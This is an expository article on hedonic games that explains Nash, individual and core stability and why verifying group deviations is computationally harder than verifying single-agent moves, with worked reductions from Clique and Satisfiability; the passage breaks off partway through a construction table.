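# Single-Agent and Group Deviations in Hedonic Games: Why Their Computational Complexity Differs

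## What is a hedonic game, and when is a partition stable?

A hedonic game is a model of how agents divide into groups, called coalitions, when each agent cares only about who is in her own coalition. An outcome of the game is a partition, which places every agent in exactly one coalition. The members of a coalition have no money to share and no further decisions to make, so an agent's preferences are a ranking of the coalitions she could belong to. The agents may be people, robots or programs. In *Hedonic games*, Aziz and Savani (2016) mention applications to research teams, coalition governments, clusters in social networks and the allocation of tasks among wireless devices.

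Most research on these games concerns stability, meaning whether any agent or group both wants to change a given partition and can do so. Some stability notions consider a single agent who leaves her coalition to join another or be alone, while everyone else stays put. Others consider several agents who leave their coalitions together to form a new one. Testing a partition against single-agent moves is usually fast, while testing it against group moves is usually much harder. Deciding whether a game has any stable partition is often harder for group moves too.

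Greenberg and Dreze (1980) introduced the idea in economics in *Hedonic Coalitions*. In their model, an agent's utility depends on both the goods she consumes and the coalition she belongs to, and they proposed two concepts of "individual stability". Brandt, Bullinger and Tappe (2023), in *Single-Agent Stability in Additively Separable Hedonic Games*, credit the subject's popularity to work that appeared two decades later, including papers by Banerjee, Konishi and Sönmez (2001) and by Bogomolnaia and Jackson (2002). The first, *Core in a simple coalition formation game*, studies groups that break away. The second, *The Stability of Hedonic Coalition Structures*, also formalises the main notions of stability for single agents. These economists looked for conditions on preferences under which stable partitions exist. Ballester (2004) gave the first results on computational complexity in *NP-completeness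 in hedonic games*, showing that deciding whether a stable partition exists can be intractable even when agents judge a coalition only by its size.

### Describing the preferences

With n agents, agent i could belong to 2ⁿ⁻¹ different coalitions, since each of the other n − 1 agents is either in or out. Each agent therefore has 16 coalitions to rank when there are five agents, and more than 500 million when there are thirty. With a hundred agents the number is about 6 × 10²⁹, so nobody can write the rankings down in full.

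Full rankings would also distort any measure of difficulty. Computer scientists judge an algorithm's running time against the length of its input, and an input that lists every coalition is enormous. Woeginger (2012), in *Core stability in hedonic coalition formation*, notes that exhaustive search can then check a partition against all groups in reasonable time. This result is of little use, because the search is fast only relative to the length of the input.

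Researchers therefore study classes of games with short descriptions. In *Simple Causes of Complexity in Hedonic Games*, Peters and Elkind (2015) formally require that the length of the description grow no faster than some fixed power of n, and that a computer can quickly tell from the description which of two coalitions an agent prefers. The complexity results for additively separable and fractional games, the two classes that matter most below, assume this condition.

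In an additively separable game every agent i has a value vᵢ(j) for every other agent j, and her utility for a coalition S is the sum

uᵢ(S) = Σ vᵢ(j), over all j in S other than i.

Being alone gives utility 0. Describing the whole game takes n(n − 1) numbers, which is 870 for thirty agents. However, additive values cannot express many preferences. For example, an agent may prefer being with either one of two others to being alone, but prefer being alone to being with both. Additive values rule this out because the sum of two positive numbers is positive.

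A fractional hedonic game uses the same n(n − 1) numbers and divides the sum by the size of the coalition, counting the agent herself:

uᵢ(S) = (1/|S|) · Σ vᵢ(j), over all j in S other than i.

Dividing by coalition size can change which partitions are stable. Aziz, Brandl and colleagues (2017) give an example in *Fractional Hedonic Games* with six agents in two groups of three. Each agent values the two others in her group and one agent in the other group at 1, and the rest at 0. The values are symmetric, meaning that any two agents value each other equally. If an agent's utility is the sum of these values, she gets 3 in the grand coalition (all six agents together) and only 2 in her group of three, so the six stay together. With the division, she gets 3/6 in the grand coalition and 2/3 in her group. Each group of three then wants to break away, and the partition into these two groups is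 the only one that no set of agents would leave.

### Five agents at a round table

A small additively separable game from Woeginger's survey illustrates every stability notion. Five agents a₀, a₁, a₂, a₃ and a₄ sit round a table, with aᵢ₊₁ on the right of aᵢ and a₀ on the right of a₄. Each agent values her right-hand neighbour at 1, her left-hand neighbour at 2, and each of the other two agents at −4.

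In the partition {a₀}, {a₁, a₂}, {a₃, a₄}, agent a₀ is alone and gets 0. Agents a₁ and a₃ are each paired with their right-hand neighbour and get 1, while a₂ and a₄ are each paired with their left-hand neighbour and get 2.

Agent a₁ gets 2 instead of 1 if she leaves a₂ and joins a₀, who sits on her left. In a single-agent deviation like this one, one agent leaves her coalition to join another existing coalition or to be alone, and everyone else stays put. Three notions of stability differ in which agents can block such a deviation.

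- A partition is Nash stable if no agent gains by a single-agent deviation, whatever the others think of it. Since a₁ gains, the partition is not Nash stable.
- A partition is individually stable if no agent has a profitable single-agent deviation that leaves every member of the coalition she joins at least as well off. Agent a₀ rises from 0 to 1 when a₁ arrives and has no reason to object, so the partition is not individually stable either.
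- Under contractual individual stability the members of the coalition she leaves must not lose either. Agent a₂ falls from 2 to 0 and can veto the move.

No other agent can gain by moving. Agent a₄ could also join a₀, but her value would drop from 2 to 1. Every remaining move leaves the agent who moves alone or with someone she values at −4, and she is no better off in either case. The partition is therefore contractually individually stable.

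For groups, the basic concept is a blocking coalition, a set of agents who would all strictly prefer to form that set over staying in their present coalitions. A partition is core stable if it has no blocking coalition, and the core is the set of all such partitions. The partition here is not core stable because {a₀, a₁} is a blocking coalition: a₀ would go from 0 to 1 and a₁ from 1 to 2. The strict core is more demanding. It is the set of partitions in which no coalition could form that makes some member better off and no member worse off, so an indifferent agent can help to upset a partition. Under both concepts, the agents left behind cannot prevent the deviation, so a₂ cannot stop a₁ from leaving.

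Moving the agents around does not help, because the game has no core stable partition and no individually stable one. Under both notions, an agent with negative utility can leave to be alone. A stable partition must therefore be individually rational, which means that no agent would rather be alone than in her present coalition. This rules out coalitions of three or more agents. Three agents at a table of five cannot all be neighbours of one another, so someone in such a coalition is with an agent she values at −4. Her neighbours contribute at most 1 + 2 = 3, which leaves her at −1 or below. Individual rationality also rules out pairs of agents who are not neighbours, since each gets −4.

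The remaining partitions contain only single agents and pairs of neighbours. Since five is odd, at least one agent aᵢ is alone. Her right-hand neighbour aᵢ₊₁ is either alone, with utility 0, or with aᵢ₊₂, with utility 1. Either way, aᵢ₊₁ would get 2 by joining aᵢ, whose own utility would rise from 0 to 1. So the partition is not individually stable, and {aᵢ, aᵢ₊₁} is a blocking coalition.

Woeginger proves the statement for the core. Sung and Dimitrov (2005), in *A Taxonomy of Myopic Stability Concepts for Hedonic Games*, trace the same game to Banerjee, Konishi and Sönmez. They credit Bogomolnaia and Jackson with using it to show that an individually stable partition may not exist. A game with no stable partition of the relevant kind is called a No-instance. Many proofs of computational hardness use such games as building blocks. Peters and Elkind, for example, use a nine-agent version of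 the table in theirs.

Contractual individual stability is weak enough that the table example has a partition satisfying it. If all five agents form the grand coalition, each gets 1 + 2 − 4 − 4 = −5 and would prefer to be alone. But an agent who leaves makes both her neighbours worse off, since they value her at 1 and 2, and either of them can block the move. The grand coalition is therefore contractually individually stable. Ballester proved that every hedonic game has a contractually individually stable partition.

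### How the notions relate

At the round table, the same pair of agents makes a partition unstable under both individual stability and the core, because joining an agent who sits alone forms a new coalition of two. In general, a partition can pass one test and fail the other. Let four agents form the partition {a, a′}, {b, b′}. Partners value each other at 1, a and b value each other at 2, and all other values are −5. Each agent gets 1. If a joins {b, b′}, she gets 2 from b and −5 from b′, for a total of −3, and b would likewise get −3 by joining {a, a′}. Agents a′ and b′ would each get −10 in the other coalition, and any agent would get 0 alone. The partition is therefore Nash stable. Yet {a, b} blocks it, because a and b would each get 2 in that coalition. Neither can form {a, b} by moving alone, because the coalition she joins would still include the other's partner.

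Core stability does not imply Nash stability either, as a game with two agents shows. Let x value y at 1 and y value x at −1. If both are alone, the partition is in the core, and even in the strict core, because y would not agree to form the pair. It is not Nash stable, because x wants to join y and Nash stability does not require y's consent. If they are together, y wants to leave, so the game has no Nash stable partition.

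If we change y's value for x to 0, the partition that leaves both agents alone is still core stable, because y gains nothing from the pair. But x can now join y without hurting her, so the partition is not individually stable. Every partition in the strict core is individually stable, because if an agent could gain by joining a coalition without hurting its members, they would together form a coalition that the strict core excludes.

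Suksompong (2015) states the main relations in *Individual and Group Stability in Neutral Restrictions of Hedonic Games*, and the examples above account for every entry in the last column.

| If a partition is … | it is also … | but it may fail … |
|---|---|---|
| Nash stable | individually stable | the core |
| individually stable | contractually individually stable and individually rational | Nash stability, the core |
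| in the strict core | core stable and individually stable | Nash stability |
| core stable | individually rational | individual stability, even in its contractual form |
| contractually individually stable | | individual rationality |

In a standard group deviation, agents leave their coalitions to form one new coalition together. The core covers only this kind of deviation. Aziz and Brandl (2012), in *Existence of Stability in Hedonic Coalition Formation Games*, describe a four-agent game with a partition that is Nash stable and in the strict core, even though two agents would gain by swapping places. The core does not rule out this swap because the two agents do not form a new coalition of their own.

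### Measuring difficulty

Complexity theory classifies yes-or-no questions by how the work of answering them grows with the length of the input. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of that length, such as the square or the cube. The class P consists of the questions that some polynomial-time algorithm answers correctly on every input. Trying every subset of the n agents does not take polynomial time when the game has a short description, because each additional agent doubles the number of subsets.

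NP is the class of questions whose yes-answers have short proofs that a computer can check in polynomial time. A standard example is Exact Cover by 3-Sets, which many results about hedonic games rely on. The input is a set of elements and a list of permitted triples, and the question is whether some of the triples cover every element exactly once. With the elements 1 to 6 and the triples {1, 2, 3}, {3, 4, 5} and {4, 5, 6}, the answer is yes, and the proof is the first and last triples, which together cover each element exactly once. With thousands of elements, such a proof would still be easy to check, but there is no obvious way to find one without trying a vast number of combinations.

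coNP is the class of yes-or-no questions whose no-answers have short, quickly checkable proofs. "Is this partition core stable?" is in coNP. If the answer is no, a single blocking coalition proves it, and checking the proof only requires confirming that each member of the coalition would gain. If the answer is yes, there is no comparable object to show, since the claim concerns all of the exponentially many coalitions.

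The class Σ₂ᵖ (read "sigma two p") is the second level of the polynomial hierarchy and contains all of NP and coNP. Its questions have the form "is there an x such that for every y a quickly checkable condition holds?", where x and y are both short. Even if someone supplies the right x, checking that the condition holds for every y is itself a coNP question.

Membership in a class only limits how hard a question can be. To show that a question is hard, we use a reduction, a polynomial-time procedure that converts every input of a question A into an input of a question B with the same answer. A fast algorithm for B would then give a fast algorithm for A, so B is at least as hard as A. A question is NP-hard if every question in NP reduces to it, and NP-complete if it is also in NP. CoNP-complete and Σ₂ᵖ-complete are defined the same way. Hardness proofs usually start from a question already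 known to be complete. For example, to prove that a question about hedonic games is NP-hard, it is enough to convert every input of Exact Cover by 3-Sets into a suitable game. Such a proof concerns the worst inputs, and many individual games may still be easy.

Complexity theorists conjecture that P, NP, coNP and Σ₂ᵖ are all different, and the claim that some of these stability questions are harder than others depends on that conjecture. If P equalled NP, all four classes would be the same, and a computer could find blocking coalitions in polynomial time. If NP equalled coNP, Σ₂ᵖ would also equal NP, and deciding whether a core stable partition exists would be no harder than the hardest existence questions for single-agent deviations.

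### Verification and existence

For every stability notion, the verification problem is to decide whether a given partition of a given game is stable, and the existence problem is to decide whether a given game has any stable partition. In the round table game, the partition into a single agent and two pairs is not core stable, because {a₀, a₁} is a blocking coalition. The game has no core stable partition at all, but proving this requires showing that every partition has a blocking coalition.

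In Woeginger's formulation, the existence problem for the core is to decide whether there is a partition π such that, for every coalition S, S does not block π. This has the Σ₂ᵖ form ∃x ∀y, with the partition as x and the coalition as y. The verification problem is to check, for a given π, that no coalition blocks it. If this check takes only polynomial time, a stable partition serves as its own certificate, so the existence problem is in NP.

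Woeginger also warns that a hard verification problem does not make the existence problem hard. In games where agents avoid enemies above all else, a core stable partition always exists, so the existence problem can be answered without any computation, yet verification is still hard. Finding a core stable partition is a third, separate problem, and it is also hard in these games.

Published results on verifying core stability can look contradictory because researchers phrase the question differently. For additively separable games, Woeginger asks whether a blocking coalition exists and calls the problem NP-complete. Aziz, Brandt and Seedig (2010), in *Stable partitions in additively separable hedonic games*, ask whether a given partition is in the core and call the problem coNP-complete. Both are reporting a theorem that Sung and Dimitrov published in 2007. The two questions have opposite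 answers on every input, so a blocking coalition proves a yes to the first and a no to the second, and the first is NP-complete exactly when the second is coNP-complete. An algorithm for either question also solves the other if its answer is reversed. If verification means deciding whether a partition is stable, then verifying core stability in these games is coNP-complete.

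## Why is one agent's move easy to check and a blocking group hard to find?

An agent who moves alone can only join an existing coalition or be alone, so a computer can try every such move. A group that breaks away can have any membership, and the number of possible groups doubles with each additional agent. Bullinger and Gilboa (2024), in *Settling the Complexity of Popularity in Additively Separable and Fractional Hedonic Games*, report the resulting gap in difficulty for both additively separable and fractional hedonic games.

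### Trying every move

An algorithm can check whether a partition is Nash stable by comparing each agent's current coalition with every other coalition she could join and with being alone. The partition is Nash stable if no agent prefers any of these alternatives.

A partition of n agents has at most n coalitions, so each agent has at most n destinations and the algorithm makes at most n² comparisons, or 2,500 for 50 agents. In *Altruism in Coalition Formation Games*, Kerkmann, Cramer and Rothe (2023) give the slightly larger bound n(n + 1) because they also count each agent's current coalition.

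In an additively separable game, the algorithm can evaluate all of an agent's options in one pass through her values. At the round table with the partition {a₀}, {a₁, a₂}, {a₃, a₄}, agent a₁ values a₀ at 2, a₂ at 1, and a₃ and a₄ at −4 each. Adding these values within each coalition gives her 2 for joining {a₀}, 1 for staying, −8 for joining {a₃, a₄} and 0 for being alone. Checking every agent this way reads each of the game's n(n − 1) values once, so it takes little longer than reading the description of the game. In a fractional game, the algorithm also divides each total by the size the coalition would have with the agent in it.

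Checking n² moves is easy only if a computer can compare two coalitions in polynomial time, as Peters and Elkind require. Suppose an agent judged a coalition by the largest set of mutual friends inside it. Finding such a set is NP-hard, so even the first of the 2,500 comparisons could take impractically long.

### When other agents must agree

Individual stability and contractual individual stability let other agents veto a move, so the algorithm must also check whether the move would make any of them worse off. For each member of the coalition that agent i wants to join, it compares how that member ranks the coalition with and without i. Under contractual individual stability, it makes the same comparison for each remaining member of the coalition i leaves.

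This adds only n − 1 comparisons for each agent i, one for every other agent j, because j is in exactly one coalition. If j is with i now, the check is whether j would lose from i's departure. Otherwise, it is whether j would lose from i's arrival. Checking contractual individual stability therefore takes at most n² + n(n − 1) comparisons, or 4,950 for 50 agents. In an additively separable game, each of these added checks needs only the sign of vⱼ(i), because j loses from i's arrival if the value is negative and from i's departure if it is positive.

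Coalition members can vote on a move instead of each holding a veto. *Deviation Dynamics in Cardinal Hedonic Games* (Zech and Bullinger, 2025) defines a family of such voting rules, which includes the familiar notions as special cases. Each rule has one quota for the coalition the agent leaves and another for the coalition she joins. A quota is the share of non-indifferent members who must favour the move. The agent who moves must always gain.

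| Stability notion | Quota in the coalition she leaves | Quota in the coalition she joins |
|---|---|---|
| Nash stability | 0 | 0 |
| Individual stability | 0 | 1 |
| Contractual Nash stability | 1 | 0 |
| Contractual individual stability | 1 | 1 |
| Separate-majorities stability | ½ | ½ |

Suppose an agent wants to leave a coalition with three other members, two of whom value her at −1 and one at 3. Under the contractual notions, the member who values her at 3 can keep her there. Under separate majorities, she may leave because two of the three are in favour, provided that a majority of the coalition she joins also approves. The algorithm makes the same n(n − 1) checks as before, but counts votes instead of looking for a single objection.

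Other restrictions are just as easy to check. *Nash Welfare in Additively Separable Hedonic Games* (2026) introduces "non-abandoning" deviations, in which an agent may not leave a coalition of two because her partner would end up alone. To check this, the algorithm only needs to count the coalition's members. Zech and Bullinger also consider a much broader class of rules, which may use any quickly computable condition on how the utilities of the agents involved change. For example, a rule could allow a move only if it raises the sum of all utilities. The algorithm then applies the condition to each of at most n² moves.

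In some models that extend hedonic games, agents also care about coalitions they do not belong to. For such models, Kerkmann, Cramer and Rothe define total individual stability, under which any agent in the game can veto a move. For every move, the algorithm may have to check whether each of the other n − 1 agents would veto it, which takes up to 122,500 checks for 50 agents. The number of checks grows with the cube of n, so it is still polynomial.

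### Too many coalitions to try

A blocking coalition can be any non-empty set of agents, and n agents have 2ⁿ − 1 such sets, or about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ for 50 agents. A computer that tests a million possibilities per second would check 2,500 single-agent moves in a few thousandths of a second, but would need about 36 years to check every coalition. Adding a 51st agent would add another 36 years to the coalition search, but at most 101 single-agent moves.

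There are so many coalitions because they can be any size. Fifty agents form only 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples, which a computer could check quickly. A partition is Pareto optimal if no other partition makes some agent better off and none worse off. The search space for this check is even larger because the alternatives are whole partitions.

A problem with a large search space can still be easy. Fifty numbers also have about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ non-empty subsets, but we can easily find the one with the largest sum by taking all the positive numbers. Some hedonic games, such as those in which agents care only about the size of their coalition, have similar shortcuts. To show that additively separable games are hard, we need evidence that no shortcut exists.

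Sung and Dimitrov (2008) point out in *Computational Complexity in Additive Hedonic Games* that nobody knows how to prove outright that a blocking coalition is hard to find. The evidence is instead a reduction from a known NP-complete problem to deciding whether a blocking coalition exists.

### From cliques to blocking coalitions

The known problem here is Clique. A graph consists of vertices, some pairs of which are joined by an edge, and a clique is a set of vertices in which every pair is joined. The problem is to decide, given a graph and a number k, whether the graph contains a clique of k vertices. Sung and Dimitrov (2005), in *On Core Membership Testing for Hedonic Coalition Formation Games*, reduced Clique to finding a blocking coalition. The reduction below is Woeginger's slightly simpler version.

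The reduction uses enemy-oriented preferences, which Dimitrov, Borm, Hendrickx and Sung introduced in 2006. Each agent regards every other agent as a friend or an enemy, and in this construction friendship and enmity are always mutual. An agent prefers coalitions with fewer enemies and, when the number of enemies is equal, those with more friends. These games are additively separable, with a friend worth 1 and an enemy worth −n, where n is the number of agents. An agent with an enemy in her coalition has at most n − 2 friends there, so her utility is at most −2 and she would rather be alone. In a coalition of s mutual friends, each agent's utility is s − 1.

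The construction starts with a graph and a number k, which we can assume is at least 3. The vertices become agents, and two of them are friends if there is an edge between them. Each vertex also gets k − 2 new agents as companions. A vertex and its companions are all friends with one another, so they form a clique of k − 1 agents, and the companions have no other friends. The partition we check consists of these cliques. We claim that this partition has a blocking coalition exactly when the original graph has a clique of k vertices.

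Let k be 4 and let the graph have six vertices, A to F. A, B, C and D are all connected to each other, and the remaining edges are DE, EF and FA. Each vertex gets two companions, which makes 18 agents, and an enemy is worth −18. The partition groups each vertex with its companions, as in {A, A′, A″}. Every agent is with two friends and no enemies, so her utility is 2.

Suppose first that the graph has a clique of four vertices, as it does here with A, B, C and D. If these four agents leave their companions and form a coalition, each has three friends and no enemies. Each agent's utility rises from 2 to 3, so {A, B, C, D} is a blocking coalition. The companions lose a friend but cannot prevent the move.

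For the other direction, suppose that some coalition S blocks the partition. Every member of S must get more than 2.

- No member can have an enemy in S, because her utility would be at most −18 + 16 = −2. So S is a clique.
- Since each member needs at least three friends, S has at least four members.
- No companion can be in S. A′ has only two friends in the whole game, A and A″, and can never get more than the 2 she has now.

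So S consists of at least four of the original vertices, with an edge between every two of them. Any four members of S form a clique in the original graph.

If we remove the edge between A and B, the graph no longer has a clique of four. Its largest cliques are triangles such as {A, C, D}, which would give each member 2, the same as now. Every agent is already in one of her most preferred coalitions, so the partition is core stable.

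The same partition is Nash stable with or without that edge. Each of the 18 agents has six possible moves, to one of the five other triples or to being alone, so there are 108 in all. If A joins B's triple, two of its three members are her enemies, and if she is alone she gets 0. We therefore can't learn whether the graph has a clique of four by trying all 108 moves. That depends on whether any of the 262,143 possible coalitions blocks the partition.

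The argument is the same for any k. Each agent starts with utility k − 2, a companion can never get more, and a blocking coalition must be a clique of at least k original vertices. The game has k − 1 agents for every vertex, so constructing it takes polynomial time. Deciding whether a blocking coalition exists is therefore NP-hard.

With six vertices and k = 4, checking all 15 sets of four vertices solves Clique. For any fixed k, this approach takes polynomial time. Clique is NP-complete because k is part of the input and can grow with the graph. A graph with 1,000 vertices has about 3.4 × 10⁴¹ sets of 20 vertices, while the corresponding game has only 19,000 agents.

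In their original proof, Sung and Dimitrov use k − 1 copies of the whole graph instead of companions. Two agents are friends if they stand for the same vertex in different copies, or for two vertices with an edge between them in the same copy. The partition puts all copies of a vertex together. For k = 4 and six vertices this also gives 18 agents, but the proof must also rule out cliques of k agents that combine different copies. If such a clique contained two copies of A and one of B, the agent for B would have to be in the same copy of the graph as both agents for A, which is impossible. Every clique of k agents therefore lies within one copy. Woeginger's proof doesn't need this step because the companions have no friends elsewhere.

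Enemy-oriented games are additively separable, so the reduction also shows that finding a blocking coalition is hard in additively separable games in general. The only values are 1 and −n, so the difficulty does not come from very large numbers in the input. Woeginger points out that the proof also covers the strict core. If the graph has no clique of k vertices, every agent is in one of her most preferred coalitions, so nobody could gain, even with the help of indifferent agents.

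The construction also works for fractional hedonic games. Dividing by coalition size turns the utilities 2 and 3 in the example into 2/3 and 3/4, so a clique of four is still better than a clique of three. An agent still gets negative utility from a coalition that contains one of its enemies. The same partition therefore has a blocking coalition in the fractional game exactly when it has one in the additively separable game.

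### Agents who care about their friends' happiness

In *Hedonic Games With Friends, Enemies, and Neutrals*, Chen, Csáji and colleagues (2022) also use a reduction from Clique to prove hardness for agents who put friends first, so the hardness does not depend on an extreme dislike of enemies. A series of papers has extended the result to agents who care about how happy their friends are.

Nguyen, Rey and colleagues introduced altruistic hedonic games in *Altruistic Hedonic Games* (2016). In these games, an agent's preferences depend on her own value for her coalition and on the values of her friends in it. Friendship is mutual. An agent's value for her coalition is n times the number of her friends in it minus the number of her enemies, where n is the number of agents, so a single friend outweighs all possible enemies. A 2022 journal paper with the same title, by Kerkmann, Nguyen and colleagues,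 distinguishes three degrees of altruism.

- Selfish-first agents look at their own value and consider their friends' values only to break ties.
- Equal-treatment agents give their own value and their friends' values the same weight.
- Altruistic-treatment agents look at their friends' values first and use their own only to break ties.

The values of several agents can be combined by taking their average or their minimum, which brings the number of versions of the game to six. In all six, a computer can calculate utilities by counting friends and enemies, so a single agent's move remains easy to check.

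An example in *Solving Four Open Problems about Core Stability in Altruistic Hedonic Games* (Rothe and Schlotter, 2025) shows how much the version matters. Agents b and c are friends with each other and with a and d, and d is also friends with e. There are no other friendships. In the grand coalition, the value is 8 for a, 14 for b, c and d, and 2 for e, who has one friend and three enemies there. If a, b, c and d left without e, the value would be 9 for a and d and 15 for b and c.

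If d is selfish-first, she refuses because her own value would fall from 14 to 9. Under equal treatment with the minimum, an agent's utility is the lowest value among herself and her friends in the coalition. In the grand coalition, d's utility is 2 because her friend e has value 2. Once e is no longer in her coalition, e's value does not count, and d's utility rises to 9. The other three go from 8 to 9, so the four agents block the grand coalition.

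Kerkmann, Cramer and Rothe see it as a major disadvantage of the hedonic model that agents ignore their friends in other coalitions. In their altruistic coalition formation games, agents consider all their friends. Agent d would then take into account that e would be alone with a value of 0 if she left. Leaving would lower d's utility from 2 to 0, so she would stay.

Kerkmann and colleagues proved in 2022 that verifying core stability in altruistic hedonic games is coNP-complete for selfish-first agents, with averages and with minima. Four cases remained open: equal treatment and altruistic treatment, each with averages and with minima. Hoffjan, Kerkmann and Rothe settled the corresponding cases for the wider, non-hedonic games in 2024. In November 2025, Rothe and Schlotter proved that the four remaining hedonic cases are also coNP-complete.

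Their proofs also start from Clique but need a more elaborate construction. When friends matter most, an agent will accept many enemies in exchange for one more friend, so a blocking coalition need not be a clique. Rothe and Schlotter therefore design the game so that a blocking coalition must be large enough to give its members a certain number of friends, but small enough that some of them have fewer enemies than they have now.

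For the minimum-based games with k = 5, the construction has an agent for every vertex and every edge of the graph, and an "incidence agent" for each end of each edge. An incidence agent is friends with the agent for her edge and the agent for the vertex at her end. Every edge also has two dummy agents, who are friends with each other, with the edge's agent and with both of its incidence agents.

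In the partition to be checked, each vertex, edge and incidence agent is in a separate circle with 55 other agents, who have no friends outside it. Each member of a circle is friends with the two nearest agents on each side, so she has four friends and 51 enemies in the circle. The two dummies of each edge form their own coalition.

Rothe and Schlotter show that if a coalition blocks this partition, each member must have at least four friends in the coalition. An agent with fewer would have a low value, which would also lower her friends' utility, so they would refuse to take part. This requirement keeps the ordinary members of a circle out of the coalition. If one of them joined, she would need all four of her neighbours, who would need theirs, until the whole circle had joined. The coalition would then have at least 56 members, and she would have as many enemies as before.

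That leaves the vertex, edge and incidence agents and the dummies. An edge agent has exactly four friends outside her circle, her two incidence agents and two dummies, so she joins the blocking coalition only if all four do. An incidence agent also has exactly four friends outside her circle, including the agent for her vertex, so she joins only if that vertex agent does. A vertex agent needs at least four incidence agents and so at least four edges. The vertices and edges represented in the blocking coalition therefore form a subgraph in which every vertex has at least four edges.

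Such a part has at least five vertices and at least 5 · 4 / 2 = 10 edges. Each edge accounts for five members of the coalition (the edge agent, two incidence agents and two dummies), so the coalition has at least 5 + 10 · 5 = 55 members. It cannot have more, because an edge agent has exactly four friends in it and with 56 members would have 51 enemies, as many as she has now. The coalition therefore represents exactly five vertices and ten edges, which form a clique.

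Conversely, a clique of five in the graph gives a coalition of 55 agents in which everyone has four friends and 50 enemies. The agents from the circles gain because they have one fewer enemy, and the dummies gain because they had only one friend before. All members have the same value, so taking the minimum over friends changes nothing. The construction works only for odd k. If k is even, one can add a vertex with edges to all the others and look for a clique of k + 1.

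The proof for averages needs different gadgets because one unhappy friend no longer determines an agent's utility. Rothe and Schlotter replace each circle with a "dome", which contains a large clique of agents with so many friends that they would lose by leaving. Only the agent at the top of the dome has friends outside it. The proof again ends by counting vertices and edges, with three agents per edge instead of five.

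These games are much larger than Woeginger's. For a graph with ten vertices and 20 edges and k = 5, his reduction produces 40 agents and the one with circles produces 3,960. Both numbers grow polynomially with the graph, which is all a reduction requires of their size. Verifying core stability is now known to be coNP-complete for all three degrees of altruism, with both averages and minima, in both the hedonic and the wider games. For the strict core, Rothe and Schlotter report only that verification is in coNP, and whether it is coNP-hard remains open.

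## How hard is it to decide whether a partition stable against single agents exists?

Deciding whether a game has a Nash stable or an individually stable partition is NP-complete in additively separable games, fractional games and many other classes. The problem is in NP because single-agent moves are easy to check. Most proofs that it is NP-hard start from small games in which some agent wants to move in every partition.

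### An upper bound from easy checking

A computer can check in polynomial time whether a given partition is Nash stable, so deciding whether one exists is in NP. The same is true for every other single-agent stability notion whose moves a computer can test in polynomial time, including those with vetoes and votes. But this does not help find a stable partition, and 50 agents can be partitioned in about 1.9 × 10⁴⁷ ways.

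Membership in NP is only an upper bound on difficulty, and some existence problems in NP are trivial. A contractually individually stable partition always exists. In an additively separable game without negative values, the grand coalition is Nash stable, because an agent who leaves it can only be alone and get 0. Without positive values, the partition in which everyone is alone is Nash stable. As Brandt and colleagues point out, the question is therefore only interesting for games with both positive and negative values. Even then, a Nash stable partition always exists if the values are symmetric.

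If all values are symmetric and non-negative, a Nash stable partition always exists, because putting all agents in one coalition is stable. According to Aziz, Brandt and Seedig, Olsen proved in 2009 that deciding whether such a game has any other Nash stable partition is NP-complete.

### Games in which someone always wants to move

An existence problem can only be hard if some games have no stable partition. For Nash stability, the smallest such game has two agents, where a values b at 1 and b values a at −1, so a joins b whenever they are apart and b leaves whenever they are together. Under individual stability, b can veto a's arrival, so the partition with both agents alone is stable. The five agents at the round table form a game with no individually stable partition.

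A No-instance shows that some games have no stable partition. To prove hardness, we need games in which the existence of a stable partition depends on whether a hard problem has a solution. The usual method is to put copies of a No-instance into a larger game, along with other agents who can stop the agents in a copy from moving between coalitions by joining the right one. Each of these additional agents represents part of a possible solution, and together they can stop all the movement only if a complete solution exists.

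Aziz, Harrenstein and Pyrga (2011) give a short proof of this kind in *Individual-based stability in hedonic games depending on the best or worst players*. They start from Satisfiability, the problem of deciding whether the variables in a logical formula can be set to true or false so that the formula is true. The formula consists of clauses, and it is true when every clause contains at least one true literal (a variable or its negation). For example, (p or q) and (not-p or q) is true if q is true.

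In the corresponding game, every agent judges a coalition by its worst member. The game has an agent for every literal, an agent for every clause, and two more agents, T and F. A literal counts as true if its agent shares a coalition with T. Each literal's agent refuses to be with the agent for its negation. T refuses to be with F or with any clause agent. Each clause agent wants to be with T, but refuses any coalition that contains F or the agent for a literal in its clause.

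For the formula above, the partition {T, not-p, q}, {F, p, not-q}, {C₁, C₂} is Nash stable. Both clause agents would like to join T, but q, which belongs to both clauses, keeps them away. The formula (p) and (not-p) has no solution. If p is with T, nothing keeps the clause agent for (not-p) away. She joins T, T leaves her, and the two-agent pursuit begins. If not-p is with T, the other clause agent does the same. In general, a Nash stable partition exists exactly when each clause agent can be kept away from T by a true literal in her clause.

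The existence problem can be easy even for a class of games that contains No-instances. Aziz, Harrenstein and Pyrga also study agents who judge a coalition by its best member and, if two coalitions tie, prefer the smaller one. The two-agent pursuit is possible in these games too, but if preferences are strict, a fast algorithm decides whether a Nash stable partition exists. Agents who like nobody must be alone in any such partition. If one of them is another agent's favourite, she will always want to join him, so no Nash stable partition exists. Otherwise, the remaining agents can form one coalition, which contains the favourite of each of its members. Aziz and colleagues conclude that a major source of hardness is that a single unacceptable member can make a whole coalition unacceptable.

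### Friends, enemies and toxicity

Peters and Elkind turn this observation into a general theorem. Each agent divides the others into friends, whom she likes at least as much as being alone, and enemies, and she ranks her friends. The theorem sets two conditions on how she compares coalitions.

First, an agent's preferences must be "consistent on pairs", meaning that she ranks coalitions of two by how she ranks the friend in each. The theorem allows any ranking of friends, so agents must be free to rank pairs as they wish.

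Second, enemies must be "toxic". Preferences are strictly {a–b}-toxic if an agent would rather be alone than in a coalition with exactly a of her friends and at least b of her enemies. The theorem requires this for three pairs (a, b): (0, 1), (1, 1) and (2, 5).

The theorem states that deciding whether a Nash stable partition exists is NP-complete for any class of games that can express such preferences, and so is deciding whether an individually stable one exists. Games in the class must also have short descriptions, and constructing the required games must take polynomial time. Both problems remain NP-complete even if friendship is mutual, nobody has more than three friends and nobody is indifferent between two friends.

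Additively separable games meet both conditions. Peters and Elkind give friends values between 4 and n + 4, in order of preference, and enemies the value −(n² + 2n). With ten agents, an enemy is worth −120, and eight friends are worth at most 8 · 14 = 112. So a coalition with even one enemy is always worse than being alone.

### From a formula to a game

The proof starts from a restricted version of Satisfiability that is still NP-complete, in which every clause has three literals and every variable appears exactly twice unnegated and twice negated. We can assume that the three literals of a clause belong to different variables.

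The version for Nash stability has one agent for every clause and nine for every variable x. Four of the nine stand for the places where x appears in the formula: x₁ and x₂ for the variable itself, and ¬x₁ and ¬x₂ for its negation. The table lists each agent's friends, and all other agents are its enemies.

| Agent | Friends, from best to worst |
|---|---|
| stalker | main |
| main | x₁, ¬x₁ |
| pos | x₁, x₂ |
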